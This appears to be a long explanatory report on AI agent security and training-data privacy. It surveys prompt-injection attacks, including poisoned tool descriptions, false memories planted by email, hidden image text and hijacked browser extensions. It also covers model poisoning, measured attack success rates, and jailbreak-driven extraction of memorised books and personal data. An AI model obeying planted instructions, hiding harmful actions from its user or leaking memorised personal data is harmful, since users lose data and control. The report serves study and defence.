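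An attacker could have used those keys to get into other machines. The attack was a demonstration and had no known victims. No single fix was available, because the weakness was in the way many products handled tool descriptions. Invariant advised developers to show users the full descriptions and to check whether they change after approval. Chu's survey of 116 papers traces every attack on agents' tools that it covers to this kind of misplaced trust, which Chu calls "principal trust inversion". Only one person sorted the papers, so a result this uniform deserves some caution.

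Prompt injection can work through stored memory once an earlier injection has left a false note there. The Hacker News (2025) reported that a website with hidden instructions could plant false notes in ChatGPT's memory if a user asked ChatGPT to summarize the site. The security company Radware later found a group of flaws, which it named ZombieAgent, in ChatGPT's connections to other apps. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* says that one version persisted and another could spread like a worm. OpenAI fixed the flaws on 16 December 2025.

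Attackers can hide instructions in images, using text too faint for a person to notice but clear enough for the model to read. In October 2025 the browser company Brave demonstrated this on Comet, a competitor's browser. When a user took a screenshot of a web page and asked about it, the assistant could read nearly invisible text from the page and act on it. A filter that checks only typed text would miss these instructions.

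### Four findings from July 2026

Four teams published work on the security of AI agents and models within about ten days in July 2026. The problems they found all involve people or programs relying on something that another party can change. Constantin (2026) argued in *AI agent security* that the teams had all found the same flaw, but only the research on memory involves indirect prompt injection in the strict sense, and the four problems need quite different repairs.

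**False memories.** Zhang and colleagues studied personal agents such as OpenClaw, which run continuously, keep notes about their user and have access to services such as email, calendars and files. They built a test of 108 cases on a working email server. In each case, the agent processed an inbox of harmless messages and one malicious email meant to plant a false note, then answered a question in a new session. The attack counted as successful only if the agent stored the false note without giving the user any sign of it, and the note later affected the agent's behaviour.

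The attacker could send only one email and received no feedback, so the researchers trained a separate model to write the emails, testing them on an imitation agent they had built. On 56 cases not used in training, the attack succeeded 87.5% of the time against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and 71.4% against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and Sonnet 4.6. An attacker could use this method to give someone's agent a false fact or preference and benefit weeks later. The experiments had no real victims. The attack remained effective against several existing defences, and no single product update would remove the problem.

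Priyadarshini (2026), in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, reports that a researcher planted a hidden compromise in an open model in about an hour for less than $100. What an attacker could gain depends on who downloads the model and what they connect it to. Poisoning differs from prompt injection, in which the model is sound and the text it reads is malicious. Removing that text ends an injection attack unless the agent has already stored something or taken an action. A poisoned model can misbehave even when every document in its context window is harmless, so the user has to discover that something is wrong with the model and then replace it.

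**Changing connectors.** PromptArmor, a security company, tracked 2,517 connectors, the links through which ChatGPT and Claude use other services. Between mid-May and the end of June, 931 (37%) changed. Their makers added 1,686 tools and rewrote the descriptions of another 1,127, according to SecurityLab's *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту?* (2026). The Dropbox connector went from 8 tools, none of which could delete data or change it irreversibly, to 24, including four that could.

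PromptArmor counted changes, most of which were presumably ordinary product development, and reported no attack. But six weeks after a company checks and approves a connector, its staff may be using something quite different. Each rewritten description also puts new text in the context window, which is the route that Invariant used in 2025. The data can also travel further than the company expects, since 189 of the 487 Claude connectors that PromptArmor examined could pass requests on to other AI suppliers.

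Claude for Chrome is an Anthropic browser extension that can operate web pages for its user. It has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. Manifold Security found that the extension did not check whether a click came from a person, so any other extension in the same browser could fake one and have Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. If the user had turned on "Act without asking" mode, this happened silently. The attacker would first have to get a malicious extension onto the victim's computer, which is a real obstacle, though people install extensions fairly casually.

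In this attack, the model correctly reads a genuine built-in task. The fault is in the ordinary software that starts the task, so this is a case of Hardy's confused deputy, and a check on the click would fix it. Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May, but Adversa AI says that researchers could still reproduce it on 7 July. TechRadar's *Claude’s AI assistant could be manipulated through browser extensions* (2026) says that Anthropic had received several warnings. The published accounts describe Manifold's demonstration but no theft from actual users.

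Other researchers soon found related problems. *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (The Hacker News, September 2026) describes an extension that could take over AI features in five browser products and, in some demonstrations, reach files and the device's sensors. On 4 November, Weizman showed in *ThisBash Escape* that an extension able to control Claude's website could use a feature called Dispatch to run programs on the user's computer, or on a different computer signed in to the same account. A malicious extension on someone's home computer could therefore expose their employer's laptop. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman, whose company sells security software, argues that the underlying design remains because other Claude features also let a website direct an agent on the user's machine.

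## How often prompt injection succeeds

A single successful prompt injection shows that an attack is possible, but a company deciding whether to connect an agent to its email also needs to know how often attacks succeed. Published success rates for one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, range from 0% to 78.6%, depending on what the agent was doing and how many times the attacker could try.

### What a success rate counts

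Testers usually work with scenarios, each of which has an ordinary task for the agent, a place where the attacker can plant text, and a harmful action the attacker wants. Suppose testers make 50 attempts at each of 20 scenarios, and 10 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The success rate per attempt is 1%, but the share of scenarios breached could be anywhere from 5%, if all ten successes came in one scenario, to 50%, if each came in a different one.

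If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the formula from the first section. With p = 0.5%, an attacker has a 39% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and a better than even chance within 139. With p = 8.5%, eight attempts give a better than even chance.

Measured success rates can differ widely from the formula's predictions. In February 2026 Anthropic published tests of Claude Opus 4.6, including some in which the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. In those tests, VentureBeat reported, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. From that rate, the formula predicts an 86% chance of at least one success after ten attempts and nearly 100% after 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

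The most likely explanation is that some scenarios are much harder to breach than others. If half the scenarios have a success rate of 35.6% per attempt and the other half can't be breached, the average for a first attempt is 17.8%, but the share of scenarios breached never rises above 50%, however many attempts the attacker makes. More generally, if scenario i has its own rate pᵢ, the share breached after k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. When k is above one and the rates differ, this share is lower than 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the average rate.

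The type of task made an even larger difference. Superalign's summary of the same tests lists a success rate of 0% after 200 attempts when Opus 4.6 worked as a coding agent with a restricted set of terminal tools, even without safeguards. An average over both settings would be a poor estimate of the success rate in either.

Success rates also depend on how much the attacker knows. More knowledge should make an attack easier, but the false-memory experiment by Zhang and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows little can still do well.

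### The 2026 competition

Much of the best public evidence comes from a three-week competition that Gray Swan ran with a $40,000 prize pool. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Anthropic proposed the competition, and the paper's co-authors include staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and two government institutes. Participants saw only anonymised model names, so they could not deliberately go easier on a sponsor's model.

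Each of the contest's 41 scenarios involved an agent that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls part of a marketing email and wants the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Software checked the action, and a language model judged the reply.

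Participants could try an attack and see the result before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 12.8% of submissions but only 3.2% of all attempts. The published rates use all attempts as the denominator, so a success that nobody submitted would have counted as a failure.

Every model failed some of the time. Attacks succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5% of attempts) and least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were at 1.0% and 1.3%. Tool-using agents were the easiest to attack overall (4.8%), followed by agents operating a screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). Gemini didn't follow this order, as its rate on screen-based tasks was 16.2%, nearly double its rate with tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios may have been harder to attack because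 they came from real transcripts, which look more like the material used in the models' safety training.

Opus 4.5 looks less secure when successes are counted by scenario rather than by attempt. In the main part of the contest, participants succeeded against it in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and against Gemini in all 37. They made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, or about 320 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, we would expect at least one success in about 80% of scenarios, rather than the 35% observed. Participants may have spread their effort unevenly, which would explain some of the gap, but the gap also fits the pattern in Opus 4.6, which was weak in a few scenarios and strong in many.

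New successes accumulated at a nearly constant rate, even against the most resistant models. The rate would have fallen as the contest went on if participants had been using up a small stock of weaknesses. For several models it rose somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone had found a method worth reusing. The steady rate doesn't mean that participants kept finding new methods, since they could reuse old ones. One participant made 63 successful attacks, across 21 scenarios and nine models, using a single template with only small changes of wording.

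#### Attacks that carry over

Dziemian and colleagues then ran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5. Attacks also often failed when rerun on the model they had originally succeeded against, so a single trial is an unreliable test of an attack.

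Dziemian and colleagues think the attacks that beat strong models exploit something more fundamental in how models follow instructions. They may be right, but a simpler explanation would account for much the same pattern. If attacks differ in strength and models differ in resistance, an attack that beats the most resistant model will usually beat the rest. On either explanation, if a developer tests a strong model with attacks collected from a weak one, a low success rate is little evidence that the strong model is secure.

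More capable models were not reliably safer. Across 13 models, the correlation between attack success rate and score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, was −0.31, which could easily be chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Among Claude models, the more capable ones did resist attacks better. The developer's training methods seem to matter more than general ability, though the sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect of ability.

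#### Whether the rates are an upper bound

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single-turn attack. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text, knew which tool call they had to cause, and could see which tools the agent had already used. A real attacker would have to find out or guess much of this. The organisers had also asked vendors to turn off the filters that normally surround some of the models. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites the contest as covering "frontier systems with deployed defenses", which is misleading about the filters.

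Other features of the contest lowered the rates. Attackers had only one turn, so they could not build up to the harmful action gradually. Attacks also had to be concealed from the user, so those that worked in plain view did not count. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its headline rate, but in nearly half of those cases its reply failed the judge's criteria. It helps a user to learn from the summary that the agent has already sent a file, but that does not undo the disclosure.

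So the figures are a reasonable upper limit for hidden, single-turn attacks on these models by people of this skill. The rates could be higher for other kinds of harmful action or for more skilled attackers.

### Rates for newer models

All 13 models in the competition now have successors, and OpenAI's figures for its own models show a large improvement. OpenAI tests them with GPT-Red, a model it trained to write attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives a 3.77% success rate for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts the rate for Astra at 0.21%, about one-eighteenth of that. OpenAI has also retired two older injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them.

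Direct injection now succeeds less often than indirect injection in these tests. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and Astra on 0.01%. This difference is to be expected, because role labels rank the user below the developer but can't determine which instructions in a document the user would want the model to follow.

The improvement doesn't extend evenly to cheaper models. In October 2026 OpenAI put GPT-6 Sol into the paid versions of ChatGPT and the smaller GPT-6 Luna into the free one. 鲍's figures in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* imply that indirect injections succeed 2.87% of the time against Sol and 4.20% against Luna. Luna's rate is twenty times Astra's, so free users may have a model that is much easier to mislead. Luna's rate is also higher than the 2.94% that TechRepublic reported for the previous Luna, so if OpenAI kept the test the same, the newer model did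 slightly worse.

Gray Swan tested Astra on a different set of 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 competitions. It estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts at each scenario would succeed. That chance averaged 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is still clear, but it is threefold rather than eighteenfold.

The two sets of results can't be converted into each other. Putting OpenAI's rates per attempt into the formula gives 44% within 15 attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with Gray Swan's 27.0%, and 3% for Astra, compared with Gray Swan's 8.5%. One possible reason is that OpenAI used its automated attacker in training as well as in testing, so Astra may be better prepared for attacks in GPT-Red's style than for those that people wrote. Gray Swan's attacks had also already succeeded against some model, which makes them stronger than an average attempt, but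 they were a fixed set that nobody revised to suit Astra.

Another test in the same system card produced a much higher rate. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task on a simulated computer where they could find a message board with posts encouraging them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had revised the test repeatedly to bring out this behaviour, so the 52% rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. Even so, the model that failed this often also resisted more than 96% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks.

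| Model | Test | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Public competition | Attempts, mostly requiring concealment | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | First attempts | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | Success within 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated attacks | Attempts | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks | Attempts | 0.21% |
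| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's selected attacks | Success within 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's selected attacks | Success within 15 attempts | 8.5% |

Only rows with the same test and unit can be used to compare models. Opus 4.5 had an attack success rate of 1.1% on the competition's screen-based tasks, and Opus 4.6 had a rate of 17.8% in Anthropic's tests with a graphical interface. The second rate is sixteen times the first, but the attackers, the scenarios and the definition of success all differed, so the numbers don't show which model is safer.

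Claude Opus 5's published rate of successful injection in July 2026 was 2.0% within 15 attempts, and Astra's was 8.5% for the same number of attempts. The two rates are comparable only if the attacks and safeguards also match. Astra's figures may not apply to the GPT-6.2 models that followed in November. Mowshowitz noted a decline in those models' resistance to jailbreaks, which are a different kind of attack, but the decline is a reason to measure injection again for each release.

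#### Longer tasks in a terminal

*INFUSE*, from October 2026, tests agents on longer jobs, such as debugging a program or deploying a system. The agent works in an isolated computer environment and issues one command at a time. It meets planted instructions where a programmer would normally look, including in file names, configuration files and the output of other programs. Nguyen and colleagues combined 40 tasks with 56 attacks, whose aims ranged from stealing login keys to inserting unverified software. They collected 41,824 runs of 19 models under attack.

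The average success rate was 19.6%, and rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. These figures come from a language model that read the record of each run and judged whether the planted text had influenced the agent's actions or decisions. When software instead checked the same runs for specific evidence, such as a changed file or a request to the attacker's address, the average was 15.4%, about a fifth lower.

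The average is a poor guide to current leading models because the 19 models include GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and several small enough to run on a single graphics card. Even the newest, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had been superseded by October. The higher rates also don't mean that terminal work is more dangerous than the competition's coding scenarios, because the models in the competition were mostly stronger and attacks usually had to be concealed to succeed.

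In *INFUSE*, models that took more steps on ordinary, unattacked tasks tended to have higher attack success rates (a correlation of about 0.50), but attacks on the same model did not succeed more often in longer runs. Length alone therefore doesn't seem to make a task dangerous. General ability was again only weakly related to resistance, with a correlation of −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Every model explicitly refused in at most 1% of runs. Agents that resisted an attack usually did so without refusing the task, so users can't rely on a refusal to warn them that something was wrong.

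A benchmark whose attacks are too weak can also make a model look invulnerable. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, which uses long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, describes itself as the only known benchmark on which any attack succeeds against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has an interest in finding such weaknesses. But if the description is correct, every other known benchmark would have given that model a perfect score. How much an attack success rate of zero shows depends on the number and quality of the attempts.

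### Attempts and losses outside the laboratory

None of these rates measures how often injection happens to real users. TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's percentages are shares of test attacks, not the probability of a breach. The number of breaches also depends on how many malicious messages reach agents.

An agent that reads 1,000 outside messages a day and follows 0.5% of the injections in them would be compromised about once every 200 days if one message in 1,000 contained an injection. If one in 100,000 did, the average wait would be about 55 years. Laboratory tests can estimate the 0.5%, but the share of messages that contain injections can only be estimated from real traffic. Dziemian and colleagues note that even a low success rate matters when agents process thousands of outside inputs every day.

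The weakest evidence from real traffic is a count of planted instructions, because it includes researchers' experiments and job applicants' attempts to improve their chances as well as attempted theft. The phishing emails that Barracuda found, mentioned in the first section, are better evidence of criminal intent because they targeted both the human recipient and an AI assistant. But finding one in an inbox shows only that somebody tried. To show that it worked, an investigator would need a record of an agent reading the message and then making the tool call the attacker wanted. To show a loss, the investigator would also have to trace money or data to the attacker and rule out an ordinary cause, such as the human recipient falling for the same email.

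The best-documented flaws in commercial products, such as EchoLeak and the one in Claude for Chrome, have no known victims. Researchers showed that each attack would work on a real product, which is stronger evidence than a laboratory result but does not show that anyone has used the attack to commit a crime.

The lack of known victims is only moderately reassuring. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's reply showed no sign of it. Someone whose data leaked this way might never learn of it, or might blame a stolen password. Because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, the company could check whether EchoLeak had affected customers. An attack on an agent running on a user's own computer may leave no record that anyone else can examine.

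## Personal data memorised in training

A prompt injection exposes data that an agent can reach while it works. Personal data can also come from the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, because training stores some passages of text in them. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to output a real person's name, email address, phone number, fax number and postal address. These details had appeared online as contact information for a software project, and the model reproduced them outside that context.

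### Why training stores some passages

Training software has the model predict each token of a passage from the tokens before it, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. It repeats this a very large number of times to reduce the loss, which for a passage x₁, …, xₙ is −Σ log f(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), where f is the probability the model gave to the actual token. Carlini and colleagues point out that the ideal way to reduce the loss is to memorise what follows every opening in the training text.

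Most of a language model's improvement during training comes from learning general patterns, such as grammar, that help it predict many passages. But no general pattern predicts a stranger's phone number, so the model can get better at predicting those digits only by memorising them.

A large language model can memorise passages from its training text even when its average loss on that text is close to its average loss on new text. For GPT-2 the difference was only about 10%, but the loss was unusually low on a small number of passages, and those were the ones the model could reproduce. Because the averages were so close, many researchers used to think that large models would store very little.

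A model is much more likely to memorise a passage that is repeated in its training data, because each copy pushes the weights in the same direction. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) found that the rate at which models reproduce a passage rises more than proportionally with the number of copies. Models very rarely reproduced passages that appeared only once.

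Model size also affects memorisation. Carlini and colleagues compared three sizes of GPT-2 using links that appeared different numbers of times on one web page in the training data. The largest model, with 1.5 billion weights, reproduced every link that occurred at least 33 times. The medium model reproduced about half of those, and the smallest none.

*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) lists rare text and longer prompts as other risk factors. Text can be rare because it appears in few places, yet be repeated many times there. GPT-2 reproduced a random string of 87 characters that occurred ten times in its training data, all in one document. Someone's phone number at the bottom of every page of a small website would also be both rare and repeated.

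*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. These are averages for particular models and tests, so they are little help in judging whether a model has stored any one person's details.

### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

Memorisation is a model's retention of specific passages from its training data, which it can then reproduce with at least some small probability. Extraction means getting such a passage out. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes memorisation as a fact about the model and extraction as a fact about its outputs. Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the training data, without necessarily recovering its contents, and this alone can be harmful. If a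 hospital trained a model only on the records of its HIV patients, anyone who learned that a person's record was included would also learn the diagnosis.

A genuine extraction shows that the model memorised the passage, and therefore that the passage was in its training data. If an extraction fails, it shows very little, because the model may not have memorised the passage or the tester may have used the wrong prompt.

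A good guess is also easy to mistake for an extraction, because a capable model can complete a common phrase that it has never seen in that exact form. Researchers therefore usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more careful test, which compares training passages with similar passages that the model can't have seen. In the paper's test of OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public, the model had to produce endings of only 10 tokens. It correctly completed 7.54% of Wikipedia passages from its training data and 1.84% of comparable passages written later, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions could be ordinary prediction.

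The same test can detect memorisation that nobody could exploit. For some books, a 50-token passage counts as memorised by Llama 3.1 70B if the model's chance of producing it is above 10⁻²⁷, because the chance for comparable unseen text is even lower. An attacker would never obtain a passage with a probability near that threshold by prompting the model repeatedly.

The 50-token rule suits personal data poorly, because a phone number is much shorter. But the chance of guessing ten random digits is one in ten billion, so even a short match can be strong evidence of memorisation if the number belongs to the person named in the prompt. Email addresses are easier to guess, since many consist of a name and an employer. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) accounts for this by checking that a model does not produce the addresses before it is trained on them.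 After training, the paper counts any address that appears in both the data and the output as an extraction.

Membership inference works rather poorly on large language models. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a single record leaves a fainter trace when a larger model trains on more data in fewer passes, and that some researchers now test for whole datasets instead. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) used one of the strongest known methods on models with up to a billion weights. Its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the probability that the method scores a random record from the training data higher than a random record from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. People usually can't use membership inference to find out whether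 a company trained a model on one of their old forum posts.

### Early experiments on GPT-2 and ChatGPT

Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2 and used several statistical measures to pick 1,800 that looked memorised. Web searches and OpenAI's checks against the training data confirmed that 604 were. Most were news, software licences, log files and similar text, but 46 contained the names of people outside the news and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. Some of the text had since disappeared from the original websites. In one case the model combined two real stories and named the victim of one crime as the perpetrator of another.

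Companies then began training models to behave as chat assistants, which seemed to solve much of the problem. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, checked the outputs of several models against nine terabytes of web text. In ChatGPT's normal replies, 0.02% of the tokens belonged to a copied passage of 50 tokens or more, compared with 0.85% for a closely related OpenAI model without the chat training.

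The researchers then found a way to make ChatGPT abandon its usual conversational style. With about $200 of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages. Of the outputs they checked for personal data, 16.9% contained some that also appeared in the web text. This rate comes from a deliberate attack, and an ordinary user would have seen far less personal data.

A follow-up test helps explain why nobody had noticed this memorisation. When Nasr and colleagues gave ChatGPT the beginnings of 1,000 passages it had already reproduced under attack, it completed only 3.5% of them exactly, whereas the related model without chat training completed 75%. Chat training had evidently hidden the passages from this usual test without removing them from the model. The researchers told OpenAI in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. They knew of no other production model on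 which their method worked.

### Books in open and production models

Most of the strongest evidence since then concerns books. They suit the purpose because researchers have a complete text to compare with the output.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. It counted a 50-token passage as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing it exactly, given the preceding 50 tokens. This standard is demanding because the probabilities of the individual tokens multiply. A model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would produce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost completely.

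Production models come with refusals and filters that open models lack. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. In their best runs, they recovered the following shares of the same Harry Potter novel in nearly exact form:

| Model | Jailbreak needed | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% |
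| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% |

These were the successes, but most experiments on the eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. The settings also differed between models, so the table isn't a ranking. Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies in September 2025. By late November Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its app, though it may have retired the model for other reasons. When the 90-day disclosure period ended in December, the method still worked on some of the systems.

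Further training can also bring memorised text back. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, trained three production models on some books and then tested them on others. GPT-4o's longest exact match was no more than 26 words before this training, and its longest matches exceeded 460 words afterwards. The evidence that models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book is much weaker. That figure includes any match of five words, pooled over a volume of output that Cooper puts at about a hundred times the length of the book. Cooper also objects that the prompts may have leaked some of the wording. Liu and colleagues report two comparisons with unrelated books, which should detect matches caused by common phrases but probably not those caused by leaks through the prompt. In their main experiment across authors, matches of more than 50 words account for only 5.6% of the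 words counted. Cooper accepts the long matches as genuine, and they are enough to show that the safety training had left memorised text in place.

These percentages shouldn't be applied to personal data, because a famous novel probably appears in the training data many times, whole and in quotations, while a private person's address may appear once or twice. The book experiments show that refusals can conceal memorised text even in recent production models, but they don't measure how often those models reveal addresses. All four models that Ahmed and colleagues tested also now have successors.

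Models also copy less of their training data in ordinary use than under attack. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) checked the outputs of three open models against their complete training data. When the models were attacked with the openings of training documents as prompts, between 0.14% and 0.52% of outputs were long exact copies. With ordinary sentences as prompts, the share was at most 0.03%. With no prompt, the models often copied as much as they did under attack, but most of that text was licences, code and templates.

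### Deduplication, filters and unlearning

Developers can address memorised personal data before training, after it, or when the model produces an answer. Google combines several methods. It filters certain personal information out of the training data for its open Gemma models. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that memorisation has fallen with each generation of these models, and attributes the fall to changes in their design and training.

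Deduplication removes repeated text, the best-established cause of memorisation, before training. It barely reduces capability, but the results depend on how finely the software searches for repeats. GPT-2's developers had removed duplicate documents, but this did not remove a string repeated ten times within one page. Nasr and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, one of which was trained on deduplicated data. They estimated that each could reproduce about 6.76 million distinct passages of 50 tokens, because the deduplication had been too coarse to help.

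An output filter blocks an answer that matches protected text. This works reasonably well for a novel, since the developer can keep a copy to compare with. Personal data are harder to filter, because the developer would need a list of everyone's private details or a reliable way to recognise them. A filter can also miss a paraphrase, and it does nothing for an open model that people run on their own computers. The developer can, however, add a filter in a day without retraining the model.

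If a person asks a company to delete their data, neither measure removes it from a model that has already stored it. The company could retrain the model without the data, but that is very expensive. With unlearning, developers try to get the same result by adjusting the finished model. They usually judge whether it worked by asking the model about the deleted material and checking that it no longer answers correctly.

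Recent work suggests that this check is too easy to pass. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, asked several families of models equivalent questions in different languages and scripts. The models appeared to have forgotten substantially more in some languages than in others, so a person who got no answer in one language might get it in another. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) warns that rephrasing a question or asking the model to play a role may also recover supposedly deleted information.

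Tests for exact copying can also miss personal data that a model has memorised. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites evidence that how readily a model repeats a text word for word does not reliably predict whether it will reveal the facts in that text when asked ordinary questions. A model that fails to recite a medical letter could still correctly name the patient's illness when asked.

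### Differential privacy

All of these measures depend on finding the right text or asking the right question. Differential privacy instead limits, mathematically, how much any one record can change what a trained model reveals. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one record. The procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

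Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A small ε means training would produce much the same range of models with or without the record. The δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit set by ε does not hold.

With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a certain letter was or wasn't in the training data, which is odds of 1 to 1. Ignoring δ, nothing they learn from the model can raise those odds above 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88%. If they start at 1%, they can reach at most about 7%. The increase from 50% to 88% is large, but it is the worst case. The limit holds even against an attacker who knows every other record and uses a method that nobody has invented yet.

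To do this, the training software works out how each record would change the weights, scales down any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the sum of the changes. The model can still learn patterns that many records share, but the noise hides most of what is peculiar to a single record. The noise harms the model less when each step averages over more records, so VaultGemma's training used about 518,000 sequences per step.

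Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights, in September 2025. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma*, describe it as the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, which is the "record" in the definition. Short documents were packed into one sequence, and long ones were split across several. When Google tested about a million training passages, it detected no memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model had shown some.

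This protection considerably reduced the model's capability. VaultGemma answered 11.2% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size without differential privacy. On ARC-E, a set of easier science questions, the scores were 51.8% and 71.3%. Google puts VaultGemma's usefulness at about the level of ordinary models from five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that it also wrote less accurately, with an average factual score of 39.5% on science topics, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. Gemma 3 also had a newer design, so privacy may not account for the whole difference. The especially large loss on trivia makes sense, though, because an obscure fact may appear in few documents, and the noise affects it in the same way as a private one.

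A less demanding option is to apply differential privacy only when adapting a model to new data. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023) describes an experiment with court cases in which GPT-2 Large revealed 23% of the personal data after ordinary training and about 3% after differentially private training. This method protects only the new data, not anything the model memorised in its original training.

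### Facts repeated across many records

The guarantee covers a change of one record. If a fact appears in k records, removing it from the training set takes k such changes, each of which can change the probabilities by a factor of up to e^ε. The combined limit is e^(kε), and the allowance δ grows too. With ε = 2, two records give a factor of about 55, and seven give about 1.2 million. A limit that high provides almost no guarantee, though it doesn't mean that the model will reveal the fact.

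VaultGemma's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and its privacy guarantee counts each copy of a sequence separately. As a result, Sinha and McKenna write, the model can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain, but if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact".

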